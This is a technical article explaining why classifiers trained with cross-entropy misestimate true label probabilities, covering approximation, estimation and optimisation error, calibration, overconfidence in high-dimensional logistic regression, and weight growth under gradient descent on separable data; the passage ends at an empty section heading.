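# Why trained classifiers miss the true label probabilities: finite samples, restricted model families and local minima

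## What cross-entropy training aims at, and three ways it can miss

A probabilistic classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each label the input might have. A spam filter takes a message and returns, say, 0.9 for "spam" and 0.1 for "not spam". A language model takes some text and returns a probability for every word that could come next. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, usually by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label that occurred.

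Cross-entropy is appealing because a classifier trained with it provably outputs the exact probability of every label, given unlimited data, a family of models that contains the right function, and an optimiser that finds the best member of that family. Real training rarely meets any of these conditions in full, as Richard and Lippmann (1991) warned in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*. The resulting errors are easy to overlook because they often leave the predicted label unchanged. A spam filter that outputs 0.9 where 0.7 is correct still files the message as spam. But some decisions depend on the probability itself. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, mention screening, pricing and triage, where a nurse would treat 0.9 and 0.7 differently.

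### The target and the loss

The true posterior, p(y|x), is the actual probability of label y given input x, under the distribution that produces the data. If seven in ten messages with certain features are spam, the true posterior for those messages is 0.7 for spam and 0.3 for not spam, and nobody who sees only those features can expect to classify more than 70% of them correctly. Adding the sender's address to the input may separate these messages into a group with a spam probability near 1 and another with one near 0. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado emphasize that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the available inputs.

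The model's own probabilities get the letter q. With two labels, a model typically computes a single number z, the logit, which can lie anywhere from minus to plus infinity. The sigmoid function then turns it into a probability:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Solving for z gives z = log(q/(1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, 0.7 to about 0.85, and 0.9 to about 2.20. In logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this kind, the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In a neural network, many layers of computation produce it. With more than two labels, the model computes one logit per label, and the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

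The loss on one example is −log q(y|x), the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 2.303 when it is 0.1, and infinite when it is zero. Cross-entropy, also known as log loss, is the average of this loss, measured in nats. The average over the whole distribution is the population loss, L(q), and the average over the n training examples is the empirical loss, Lₙ(q).

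Training lowers the empirical loss by gradient descent. The program computes how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent estimates these slopes from one randomly chosen example or a small batch, so each step takes the same amount of computation however large the training set is.

### Why the true posterior is the minimum

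At a fixed input x, the expected loss is the sum over labels of p × (−log q). Split the logarithm by writing −log q = −log p + log(p/q), and the expected loss falls into two sums:

sum of p × (−log q) = sum of p × (−log p) + sum of p × log(p/q)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the label at x. It contains no q, so training cannot touch it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), the extra cross-entropy paid for using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. Averaging over inputs gives the identity on which everything later depends:

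population cross-entropy = entropy of the labels + expected KL divergence

The divergence KL(p‖q) is never negative. For any positive t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q/p, multiplying by p and summing over the labels shows that the sum of p × log(q/p) is at most the sum of q − p, which is at most zero because both sets of probabilities add to 1. The first sum is −KL(p‖q), so KL(p‖q) is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q = p for every label. The true posterior is therefore the unique minimiser of population cross-entropy. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove this in *Dynamics to decision* for two labels and for many. The loss doesn't constrain the classifier on inputs that never occur, so to conclude that the minimiser equals the posterior at every point, they assume that inputs can fall anywhere in the region and that both functions are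 continuous.

Take the messages with a true posterior of 0.7 and a model that outputs 0.9. The divergence is

0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154 nats

The entropy at 0.7 is 0.611 nats, so the model's expected loss on these messages is 0.765 nats, an excess of 0.154. The predicted label is the same as before, since 0.7 and 0.9 are both above one half. An output of 0.5, which is equally far from 0.7, would add only 0.082 nats to the entropy. The output of 0.9 is overconfident, meaning that it is closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies warrant, and here it adds nearly twice as much loss as the equal error in the other direction.

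A cross-entropy of 0.765 on fresh data could come mostly from the entropy of the labels or mostly from the model's divergence from the true posterior. A perfect model on a noisier problem could score the same. To know the divergence exactly, researchers usually have to generate data from a posterior they chose.

### Why the minimised training loss is too low

Computing the population loss requires the true distribution, which is unknown, so training minimises the empirical loss instead. This is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the n training labels, and the empirical loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, divided by n. The parameters that minimise the empirical loss are therefore the ones that make the observed labels most probable.

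For a model fixed before anyone looks at the data, the empirical loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. The estimate can become biased when the same sample is also used to choose the model. Let b be the model in the family with the lowest population loss L, and let m be the maximum-likelihood fit. Because m minimises the training loss Lₙ, Lₙ(m) is at most Lₙ(b) on every training set. Averaged over training sets, Lₙ(b) equals L(b), so the training loss of m is on average at most L(b), while its population loss is at least L(b). *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) uses the same two facts in its argument. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives a similar caution about error rates. A standard bound keeps the training and population error of one given function within about 1/√n of each other, but it does not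 cover a function optimised on the sample.

Suppose, for example, that the filter has a single parameter, one logit shared by all messages with a 0.7 probability of being spam, and that the training set holds ten of these messages, eight of them spam. The maximum-likelihood fit outputs 0.8, and its training loss is 0.500 nats. But the best possible loss on these messages is 0.611, and the population loss of a model that outputs 0.8 is 0.639. The training loss is therefore lower than any model can achieve on average on new messages. Some samples give a higher training loss (six spam messages out of ten would give 0.673), but the minimised training loss averages 0.556 over random samples of ten.

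### Three parts of the excess loss

The excess loss is the amount by which a trained model's population loss exceeds that of the true posterior. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, the founders of statistical learning theory, split it in the 1970s into a part due to the family of models and a part due to the finite sample. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a part for the optimiser. Let t be the model that training actually returned. Then

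L(t) − L(p) = (L(b) − L(p)) + (L(m) − L(b)) + (L(t) − L(m))

and the brackets are, from left to right, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. The sum is trivially correct, as L(b) and L(m) cancel. Bottou and Bousquet average each term over training sets, and they assume that b and m exist and are unique, which some training sets violate: had all ten messages been spam, the loss would have kept falling as the logit grew, with no best fit to arrive at.

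**Approximation error,** L(b) − L(p), is the excess loss that remains at the best member of the family, however much data there is. By the identity above, it equals the expected KL divergence from the true posterior to b. A family is well-specified if it contains the true posterior, in which case its approximation error is zero, and misspecified otherwise. Logistic regression is well-specified in a case Panahi and colleagues work with, where two classes are equally common and the inputs of each form a round Gaussian cloud of the same width. The true log-odds are then a linear function of the input, which logistic regression can express. If one cloud were wider than the other, the log-odds would also contain squared terms, which logistic regression on the raw inputs cannot express.

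**Estimation error**, L(m) − L(b), comes from fitting a sample instead of the full distribution. It cannot be negative, since b has the lowest population loss in the family. For families with d adjustable weights, Bottou and Bousquet quote a general upper bound proportional to √(d/n), which they note is often pessimistic. Under further conditions, the rate improves to roughly d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. These bounds assume a bounded loss, and cross-entropy is bounded only if the logits are kept bounded. Their proof also shows that the estimation error is, on average, no larger than the gap between the fitted model's population loss and its training loss. The gap can be much larger than the estimation error. In the ten-message sample, the gap is 0.639 − 0.500 = 0.139 nats, while the estimation error is 0.639 − 0.611 = 0.028 nats.

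**Optimisation error,** L(t) − L(m), can be negative, unlike the other two errors. The optimiser lowers the empirical loss, but L is the population loss, and a model that fits the sample less well may fit the population better. If the ten-message model starts at a logit of 0 and takes gradient steps of size 1, its output rises from 0.500 to 0.574, 0.628, 0.668 and 0.696 over the first four steps, on its way to 0.8.

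| Model output | Empirical loss (8 spam in 10) | Population loss (truth 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (start) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.696 (after four steps) | 0.528 | 0.611 |
| 0.800 (maximum-likelihood fit) | 0.500 | 0.639 |

Stopping after the fourth step would give an optimisation error of −0.028, which cancels the estimation error almost exactly. Ending training before the empirical loss reaches its minimum is called early stopping, and *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* describes it as a popular technique that often improves the loss on new data. It helps here because the true probability happens to lie between the starting point and the sample frequency. With six spam messages in the sample instead of eight, training would have headed for 0.6, and each skipped step would have made the model worse.

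Bottou and Bousquet argued more broadly that, because the empirical loss is only an approximation, minimising it to many decimal places wastes effort. When computing time is the constraint, it can work better to optimise less precisely and process more examples. In their analysis, stochastic methods were the worst optimisers but gave the best results on new data. However, they assumed a convex loss, which has no local minima worse than the global one. Neural networks don't guarantee this, and their optimisation error can be large and positive.

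Bias and variance do not correspond to approximation and estimation error, although Brown and Ali (2024) found numerous sources that treat the two splits as equivalent. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* proves that approximation error is only one component of bias, and that estimation error contributes to both bias and variance. When Brown and Ali fitted deeper and deeper regression trees to synthetic data, the bias fell to zero after depth six although the approximation error was still positive. They explain that the average of many fitted trees need not belong to the model family and can fit better than any single member. Zero bias is therefore not evidence that a family is well-specified.

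### From excess loss to error in the probabilities

A loss in nats is an awkward thing to interpret. For two labels there is a simple conversion. Hold p fixed and vary q: the slope of KL(p‖q) is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The product q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, so the slope is always at least four times the distance from p. Adding up the slope from p to q gives

KL(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)²

and averaging over inputs gives the bound: the mean squared error of the probabilities is at most half the excess loss in nats. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, derives the same constant from the curvature of the entropy. In the earlier example the squared error is 0.04 and half the divergence is 0.077, so the bound holds with room to spare. For the output of 0.5 it is nearly exact, 0.04 against 0.041.

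With more than two labels, a result in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) bounds the squared error, summed over all labels, by twice the excess loss. With two labels, the sum counts the same error twice, so the resulting bound on the squared error for either label is twice Agarwal's.

Because the excess loss bounds the square of the error in the probabilities, a small excess loss still allows a sizable error. An excess loss of 0.02 nats is small compared with an entropy of 0.6, but it allows a typical error of 0.1. To guarantee a typical error of 0.01, the excess loss must be below 0.0002 nats. A test set of ten thousand messages whose true label probability is 0.7 measures the loss with a standard error of about 0.004, which is twenty times that threshold. The bound also applies only to the average error, so the error on a rare kind of input can be far larger.

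The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, so a small error in probability doesn't guarantee a small divergence. Suppose the true probability is 0.01 and the model outputs 0.0001. The two differ by less than 0.01, but the divergence is 0.036 nats, more than 180 times the minimum the inequality gives for an error of that size. Near 0 and 1, cross-entropy is sensitive to the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities of the rarer outcome, so small absolute errors on rare events can produce a large excess loss.

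### Calibration is a weaker demand

The true posterior is usually unknown, so people often check calibration instead. A classifier is calibrated if, for every probability v that it outputs, a fraction v of the inputs given that probability have the label. Anyone with enough labelled data can test this by grouping predictions by probability and counting how many inputs in each group have the label.

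Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use a small example to show how little calibration guarantees. Two kinds of input are equally common, and the true posterior is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. A model that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly calibrated, because half of all inputs have the label. Yet its prediction is off by 0.4 on every input, and its excess loss is 0.368 nats. If the model family contains only constant predictors, this model is the best one in it, so the whole 0.368 is approximation error.

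Another model outputs 0.7 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. It is miscalibrated, because 90% of the inputs that receive 0.7 have the label. It is still much closer to the true posterior than the constant, which is better calibrated. Its mean squared error is 0.04, against 0.16 for the constant, and its excess loss is only 0.116 nats.

Splitting the excess loss a second way, into calibration error and grouping loss, explains the discrepancy. Let c be the frequency of the label among inputs that share the same model output. The calibration error is the expected divergence from c to the output. The grouping loss is the expected divergence from the true posterior to c, which *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes as capturing how the true probabilities vary around their average among inputs that share an output. (*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses the term refinement error for the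 grouping loss plus the entropy.) The constant model has zero calibration error and a grouping loss of 0.368, while the other model has a calibration error of 0.116 and zero grouping loss.

The difference affects which repairs work. Recalibration, a common fix, replaces each output with the label's observed frequency among held-out examples that received that output. It would turn 0.7 into 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.1, recovering the true posterior exactly. It would do nothing for the constant model, because it uses only the model's output and so cannot separate inputs that received the same one.

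## Logistic regression with five samples per parameter

When logistic regression is fitted to data that follow a logistic model, the family is well-specified and the loss is convex, so any error in the fitted probabilities is estimation error from the finite sample. Sur and Candès (2018) showed in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* that this error can still be large with five or ten examples per feature, although statistics courses often treat it as harmless at that point.

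In this section, each example has d numerical features, the true logit is a weighted sum of these features, and training estimates the d weights from n examples.

### The classical prediction

If d stays fixed while n grows, the excess loss of the maximum-likelihood fit follows a simple law. Close to the true weights, the population loss is shaped like a bowl. The excess loss is half the squared distance from the bottom, with each direction weighted by how sharply the bowl curves in it. The fitted weights land at random around the bottom, and their variance in any direction is 1/n divided by the curvature in that direction. The curvature therefore cancels, and each of the d directions adds 1/(2n) to the expected loss, whatever the features and the true weights happen to be:

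expected excess loss ≈ d/(2n) nats

The full statement is that 2n times the excess loss tends to a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables and has mean d. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) starts from this result.

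On average, the training loss falls below the best achievable loss by the same amount, d/(2n). *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) adds this quantity back to correct for overfitting. The approximation is decent even for tiny samples. For the spam filter with one parameter and ten messages, the formula gives a shortfall of about 0.05 nats, and the actual shortfall was 0.055.

With 4,000 examples and 800 features, the formula predicts an excess loss of 0.1 nats.

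### The simulation

Sur and Candès used those numbers, with independent Gaussian features and weights scaled so that the true logit had a variance of 5. About 95% of the true probabilities then lie between 0.011 and 0.989. The problem is moderately difficult, and the data set meets the five-to-one rule.

They then plotted the 800 fitted weights against the true ones. The points lay around a line of slope 1.499, instead of the slope of 1 that classical theory predicts, so the fit exaggerated the effect of a typical feature by about half. Linear regression does not have this bias. Having many features makes its estimates noisier but leaves them centred on the true values. In logistic regression, some combination of the 800 features will agree with the labels by chance, so the labels in the sample look more predictable than they are, and larger weights then lower the training loss.

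The fitted weights also varied more than the textbook formula predicts. In a variant where half the true weights were zero, Sur and Candès redrew the data 10,000 times and found that the fitted values of the zero weights had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the formula. As a result, a significance test that should flag a useless feature 5% of the time flagged one 10.8% of the time.

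An input with a true probability of 0.80 has a logit of 1.39. The inflated slope raises this to 2.08, which gives a predicted probability of 0.89. This calculation ignores the noise in the weights, which matters at least as much. The errors in 800 weights add up to a random error in the fitted logit with a standard deviation of about 2.1, almost as large as the spread of the true logits (2.2). For inputs with a true probability of 0.80, about two thirds of the predicted probabilities fall between 0.49 and 0.985, and about one in six falls below one half.

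The entropy of the labels given the inputs is 0.435 nats in this problem. Putting Sur and Candès's values for the slope and the noise into the cross-entropy gives the fitted model a population loss of 0.679, an excess of 0.24 instead of the predicted 0.1. That loss is only slightly lower than the 0.693 of a model that outputs 0.5 for every input, even though the fitted model predicts about 73% of the labels correctly, compared with 79% for the true posterior.

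These values come from a theory that is exact only in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio, but it is close at ordinary sample sizes. At ten examples per feature, the theory gives a slope of 1.168, and simulations with 200, 400 and 800 features gave 1.170, 1.169 and 1.168. At that slope, a true probability of 0.80 becomes 0.83, again ignoring noise. The slope rises with d/n and with the strength of the signal, and it approaches 1 only as d/n approaches 0. Sur and Candès found the slope of 1.499 again when they replaced the Gaussian features with simulated genetic variants, which take the values 0, 1 and 2, so the effect is not limited to Gaussian data.

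### When no best fit exists

With enough features, the inflation of the weights becomes infinite because the training set becomes linearly separable, meaning that some set of weights puts every example on the correct side of the boundary. Doubling those weights makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the training loss, and this remains true however many times they are doubled. No finite weights minimize the loss, so the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist. The same would have happened with the spam filter if all ten messages had been spam.

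A linear classifier can separate a data set perfectly even when the labels are pure noise. Cover showed in 1965 that if the labels are coin flips unrelated to the features, a large data set is almost certainly separable when it has fewer than two examples per feature (d/n > 1/2) and almost certainly not when it has more than two.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out what happens when the labels do depend on the features. They assumed Gaussian features, which let them rotate the data so that a single feature carries the whole signal and the other d − 1 are noise. The data are separable when some combination of the noise features can make up for the examples that the signal feature gets wrong. For balanced classes, the transition happens when d/n reaches

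h = the minimum over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²]

where Z is a standard normal variable, and V is the signal feature, standardised, with its sign flipped whenever the label is negative. If there is no signal, V is a standard normal variable too. Then tV − Z is symmetric around zero with variance 1 + t², the maximum keeps half of that, and the smallest value is one half, at t = 0. This is Cover's threshold. A strong signal makes V almost always positive. A large negative t then makes tV − Z negative nearly everywhere, and h shrinks towards zero.

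The estimate therefore needs more examples per feature to exist when features and labels are more strongly related. For a signal variance of 5, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.33, or three examples per feature. Sur and Candès's simulation, at d/n = 0.2, had a finite best fit, but the margin was not wide. It used 800 features, and its 4,000 examples would have supported about 1,300.

Candès and Sur proved that the maximum likelihood estimate goes from almost always existing to almost never existing within a band of d/n whose width shrinks like 1/√n. They checked this with 50 simulated data sets of 4,000 examples per setting. Unbalanced labels also lower the threshold. When 90% of the labels were positive and the features were irrelevant, the predicted threshold was 0.255. In the simulations, the estimate always existed below 0.24 and never above 0.28.

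### Overconfidence at every level

An inflated slope suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it, because calibration concerns the label frequency among inputs that receive the same output. For Gaussian features, Bai, Mei and colleagues proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) that plain logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is correct and there are far more examples (n) than weights (d). Overconfidence therefore doesn't require a model large enough to memorise the training set, which is how many researchers had explained it in neural networks. For every output v between 0.5 and 1, the true frequency of the label is lower than v by about C × d/n when d/n is small, where C is positive and depends on v and the signal strength. For an output of 1 − v, the true frequency is higher than the output by the same amount.

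The proof starts from an exact formula. Let w be the true weight vector, m the fitted one, and θ the angle between them. Among inputs that receive the output v, the frequency of the label is the average of

sigmoid( (|w|/|m|) × cos θ × logit(v) + |w| × sin θ × Z )

over a standard normal Z. Two things therefore separate the output from the truth. The factor in front of logit(v) is less than 1 if m is too long or points in the wrong direction, and this pulls the true frequency towards one half. The Z term stands for the part of the true logit that the fitted weights miss. Its mean is zero, but the sigmoid flattens out as the logit grows, so upward swings raise the probability less than downward swings lower it. Averaging therefore pulls the frequency down further.

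With 800 features and 4,000 examples, the fitted vector has length 3.97, the true one has length 2.24, and the angle between them is about 32 degrees. An output of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20. Multiplying by the first factor, 0.476, reduces the logit to 1.05, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74. Averaging over Z lowers this to 0.69, so the model is right about 69% of the time when its output is 0.9. With ten examples per feature, it is right about 81% of the time at the same output. Halving d/n roughly halves the gap between output and frequency, from 0.21 to 0.09, as expected from the theorem.

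The sign of the gap still had to be established in general. Earlier work on the proportional limit, including Sur and Candès's, had shown that |m| and θ converge to fixed values, but those values solve three nonlinear equations with no explicit solution. Bai and colleagues expanded the solution for small d/n, obtained explicit coefficients, and found that both effects contribute to overconfidence.

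The theorem is about a limit in which d grows in proportion to n. If d stays fixed, the gap at any given output shrinks like 1/√n and is about equally likely to have either sign, as in the spam example. Bai and colleagues argue that the proportional limit describes practice better. Their simulations support this for d as small as 100. At that size, the fitted models were overconfident at every ratio tried, from d/n = 0.01 to 0.25, and the measured curves were almost identical to the predicted ones.

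They also fitted a multi-class logistic regression to 25,000 real images from five categories of CIFAR-10, a standard data set. They then drew new labels at random from the fitted probabilities, so that the model was correct for the new labels. Fits to the new and the original labels were both overconfident, but the fit to the original labels was less so. This suggests that the errors of a misspecified model family do not simply add to the overconfidence caused by finite data.

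Does maximum likelihood always produce overconfidence, then? Bai and colleagues considered other functions in place of the sigmoid, each with a convex loss matched to it so that the true weights remain the best ones. Any smooth, symmetric function that flattens out steadily above zero, as the sigmoid does, gives overconfidence at every level. To get the opposite, they built a function that steepens at first:

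½ + (z − sin z)/(4π), for z between −2π and 2π

Averaging over Z now raises the frequency for small positive logits, so the fitted model is underconfident there. The effect is weak and appeared in the simulations only for outputs between 0.50 and 0.51. No function of this kind can be underconfident everywhere, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the function must eventually flatten out.

The error on individual inputs is also larger than a calibration gap of order d/n suggests. With an excess loss of d/(2n), the typical error in the probabilities can be as large as half of √(d/n). At 100 examples per feature, that is 0.05, while the calibration gap is on the order of 0.01. Most of the error is noise that differs from input to input and largely averages out among inputs with the same predicted probability.

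### Guarantees for a given sample size

We can't tell from limits alone how many examples are enough. Chardon and colleagues, in a paper revised in February 2026, give bounds that hold for any n and d. The bounds also depend on the signal strength B, which is the larger of 2.72 and the length of the true weight vector when the features have unit variance.

For Gaussian features and a correct model, a finite estimate exists with high probability once n exceeds a constant times B × d, and probably doesn't exist when n is below a smaller constant times B × d. Above the first threshold, the excess loss is at most a constant times (d + t)/n, except with probability e^(−t). Enough data for the estimate to exist is therefore enough for it to reach the classical rate of d/n. Earlier bounds needed an extra factor of B³ or log n. The constants are unspecified, so the result is compatible with the simulation's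 0.24 nats but cannot replace the exact limit when d/n is 0.2.

A stronger signal makes the labels easier to predict and the direction of the weight vector easier to estimate, but it makes the vector's length, B, harder to estimate. The error in direction is of order √(d/(Bn)), and the error in length is of order √(B³d/n). If B grows fourfold, the error in direction halves, while the error in length grows eightfold and so doubles relative to B. Since the length determines how close the probabilities are to 0 and 1, a classifier trained on data with a strong signal can predict labels well and still estimate their probabilities poorly.

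An input far from the boundary carries almost no information about how long the weight vector should be, because its label is nearly certain and any long vector in roughly the right direction predicts it. Only inputs with a true probability well away from 0 and 1 carry much information about the length, and their share of the data falls like 1/B. The overall loss stays of order d/n because errors in length matter only on that small share of inputs.

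Gaussian features are a favourable case, because they always put some inputs near the boundary. If instead every feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance and only one has a nonzero weight, B, then the true logit is always B or −B and no input is near the boundary. The label disagrees with that feature in only about an e^(−B) fraction of examples, so learning the weight takes a number of examples exponential in B. Chardon and colleagues show that, with independent ±1 features, for some directions of the true weights the Gaussian guarantees hold only while B is a small constant, and for others they hold up to about √d.

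Some of the guarantees weaken if the logistic model is wrong. The curvature no longer cancels, so the chi-square limit fails. The excess loss, measured from the best logistic model instead of the true posterior, is at most of order (d + Bt)/n, up to powers of log B. The d term is the same as before, so the bound is no worse for a typical sample. The t term, which covers unlucky samples, is B times larger, and Chardon and colleagues construct an example with Gaussian features in which this increase occurs.

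### Rescaling the weights

If the fitted weights are too large by a known factor, dividing by that factor corrects them. The factor depends on the signal strength, which is unknown, so Sur and Candès estimate the signal strength with a method they credit to Boaz Nadler and Rina Barber. They draw smaller and smaller random subsets of the training data until about half the subsets of a given size are linearly separable. This locates the existence threshold, and they then solve the threshold formula for the signal strength. On the simulated data set, the method estimated the factor as 1.511, against the theoretical 1.499, and the corrected weights were nearly unbiased.

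Sur and Candès describe the resulting predictions as fairly unbiased too. They are unbiased in the sense that, for inputs with a given true probability, the corrected logits are centred on the true logit. The model is still not calibrated, because the inputs that receive a high output include many whose logits noise has pushed upwards. A corrected output of 0.9 corresponds to an average true probability of only about 0.78. Calibration requires multiplying the original fitted logits by about 0.38, a much larger reduction than dividing by 1.499.

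| Probabilities used (800 features, 4,000 examples) | Population loss | Excess loss | Label frequency where output is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every input | 0.693 | 0.26 | – |
| Maximum-likelihood fit | 0.679 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Fitted logits divided by 1.499 | 0.568 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Fitted logits multiplied by 0.38 | 0.525 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| True posterior | 0.435 | 0 | 0.90 |

*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) derives a formula in terms of the angle θ that gives the factor of 0.38. Li and Sur replace each fitted logit with the average probability it implies over the unknown part of the true logit, much as in the formula of Bai and colleagues. They prove that no other function of the fitted logit comes closer to the true posterior in KL divergence. The remaining 0.09 nats is therefore grouping loss, caused by fitted weights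 that point 32 degrees away from the true weights.

Li and Sur also show that Platt scaling, an old and popular method that fits a slope and an offset to the logits on held-out data, converges to nearly the same answer as the held-out set grows. In one test, they took image features from a pretrained network, simulated the labels, and trained on 300 examples with 512 features. The average gap between output and frequency was 0.124 before any correction, 0.056 after Platt scaling with 100 held-out examples, and 0.026 with 500. The formula based on the angle reached 0.020 with no held-out labels, but only because Li and Sur supplied the true angle. Their method of estimating the angle was unstable on real features.

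Reusing the training data cannot safely replace testing on held-out examples. Several standard bootstrap methods refit the model on resampled copies of the training set to estimate how much its training performance overstates its performance on new data. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) shows that these estimates can remain biased in this setting no matter how many resamples are used.

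### Penalising large weights

Regularisation reduces the inflation during training by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. It also guarantees finite weights when the data are separable. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) extends Sur and Candès's theory to penalised fits and derives exact limits for the slope and the noise. With an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, increasing the strength lowers both. Lower noise always helps, but the slope eventually drops below 1, so the squared error of the weights is smallest at an intermediate strength. Bai and colleagues add that an L2 penalty generally improves calibration as long as it shortens the weight vector without turning it much further from the direction of the true weights, and that the best strength for accuracy may not be the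 best for calibration.

Choosing the penalty's strength takes data, but an alternative due to Firth (1993) has nothing to tune. It adds to the log-likelihood half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. The determinant falls toward zero as the probabilities approach 0 and 1, so the penalty keeps the weights finite whenever the features are not redundant. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, ran the method at 100 combinations of dimension, signal strength and class balance, with 2,000 examples each. At the 22 combinations where a maximum-likelihood estimate should exist, the slope averaged 1.016. Where it should not exist, the method shrank the weights too much, but a simple power law in the dimension and the signal strength closely predicted the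 amount of shrinkage, except when the classes were very unbalanced. The law is a conjecture. Even when the slope is 1, the noise remains, so these probabilities can still be overconfident for the same reason as the debiased ones.

When only a few features matter, an L1 penalty can do much more than correct the slope. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. If s of the d true weights are nonzero, the best achievable excess loss is of order s × log(ed/s)/n, according to *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026). For 10 relevant features out of 800, this replaces the 800 in d/n with about 54, up to constants. Maximum likelihood and any method that treats all directions in the feature space alike cannot exploit the sparsity, even with early stopping, so their excess loss remains of order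 d/n.

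## Training until every label is fitted

Logistic regression with 800 weights had a finite best fit to 4,000 examples, but with at least as many weights as examples it usually has none. Suppose the weights must give every positive example a logit of exactly 1 and every negative example a logit of exactly −1. Each example then contributes one linear equation in the weights. If d is at least n, and no example's features are a weighted sum of the other examples' features, these equations have a solution for any labels, even coin flips. The training set is therefore linearly separable however noisy its labels are, and the model is well past the existence threshold of the previous section. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the noisy ones.

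### Why the weights never stop growing

Let s be an example's signed logit, which is the logit if the label is positive and minus the logit if it is negative. The loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−s)), which is close to e^(−s) when s is large. If the weights separate the training set, every s is positive, so scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, as in the previous section.

The training loss also has no flat point at finite weights where gradient descent could stop. Moving the weights slightly in a separating direction raises s for every example, even from a starting point that misclassifies half of them, so the loss always slopes downhill in that direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) used this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* to prove that gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the training loss to zero and the length of the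 weight vector to infinity.

The direction of the weight vector settles. If two training examples have features of similar size and signed logits of 5 and 10, their losses are 0.0067 and 0.000045, and the first affects the next step almost 150 times as strongly. This ratio increases as the weights grow, until only the examples nearest the boundary influence the direction. In the limit, the boundary is the maximum-margin separator, the one whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, computes the same boundary directly.

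The growth is slow. If the nearest examples have a signed logit of g, the slope of the loss is roughly e^(−g), so g increases at that rate, and after t steps it is about log t. Soudry and colleagues proved that

w(t) = v × log t + remainder

where v is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a signed logit of at least 1. For almost every data set the remainder stays bounded. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the error in direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Doubling the logits reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. By then the training loss has looked like zero for a long time, while the probabilities are still creeping towards 0 and 1.

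Larger logits raise the expected loss on new inputs whose labels are uncertain. For an input with a true probability of 0.7, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.611 nats. A logit of 5 gives 1.51 nats and a logit of 10 gives 3.00. Each further unit of logit adds 0.3, the probability of the less likely label. The population loss therefore grows roughly like log t.

Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

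| Epoch | Length of last layer's weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The predicted labels improved while the loss on held-out images more than doubled. Soudry and colleagues concluded that the validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop training and recommended watching the error rate instead. That is good advice for someone who needs only labels, but not for someone who needs probabilities. The entropy of the labels is the same at every epoch, so the entire 0.66-nat rise in loss is added divergence from the true posterior.

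Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers linear models and, under restrictive conditions, a single layer of a deep network. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The result also depends on the optimiser. In a small example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, did not reach the maximum-margin direction. But any optimiser that drives a linear model's training loss to zero makes its weights diverge, because the loss is zero only in the limit of infinite weights.

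### Stopping before the fit is complete

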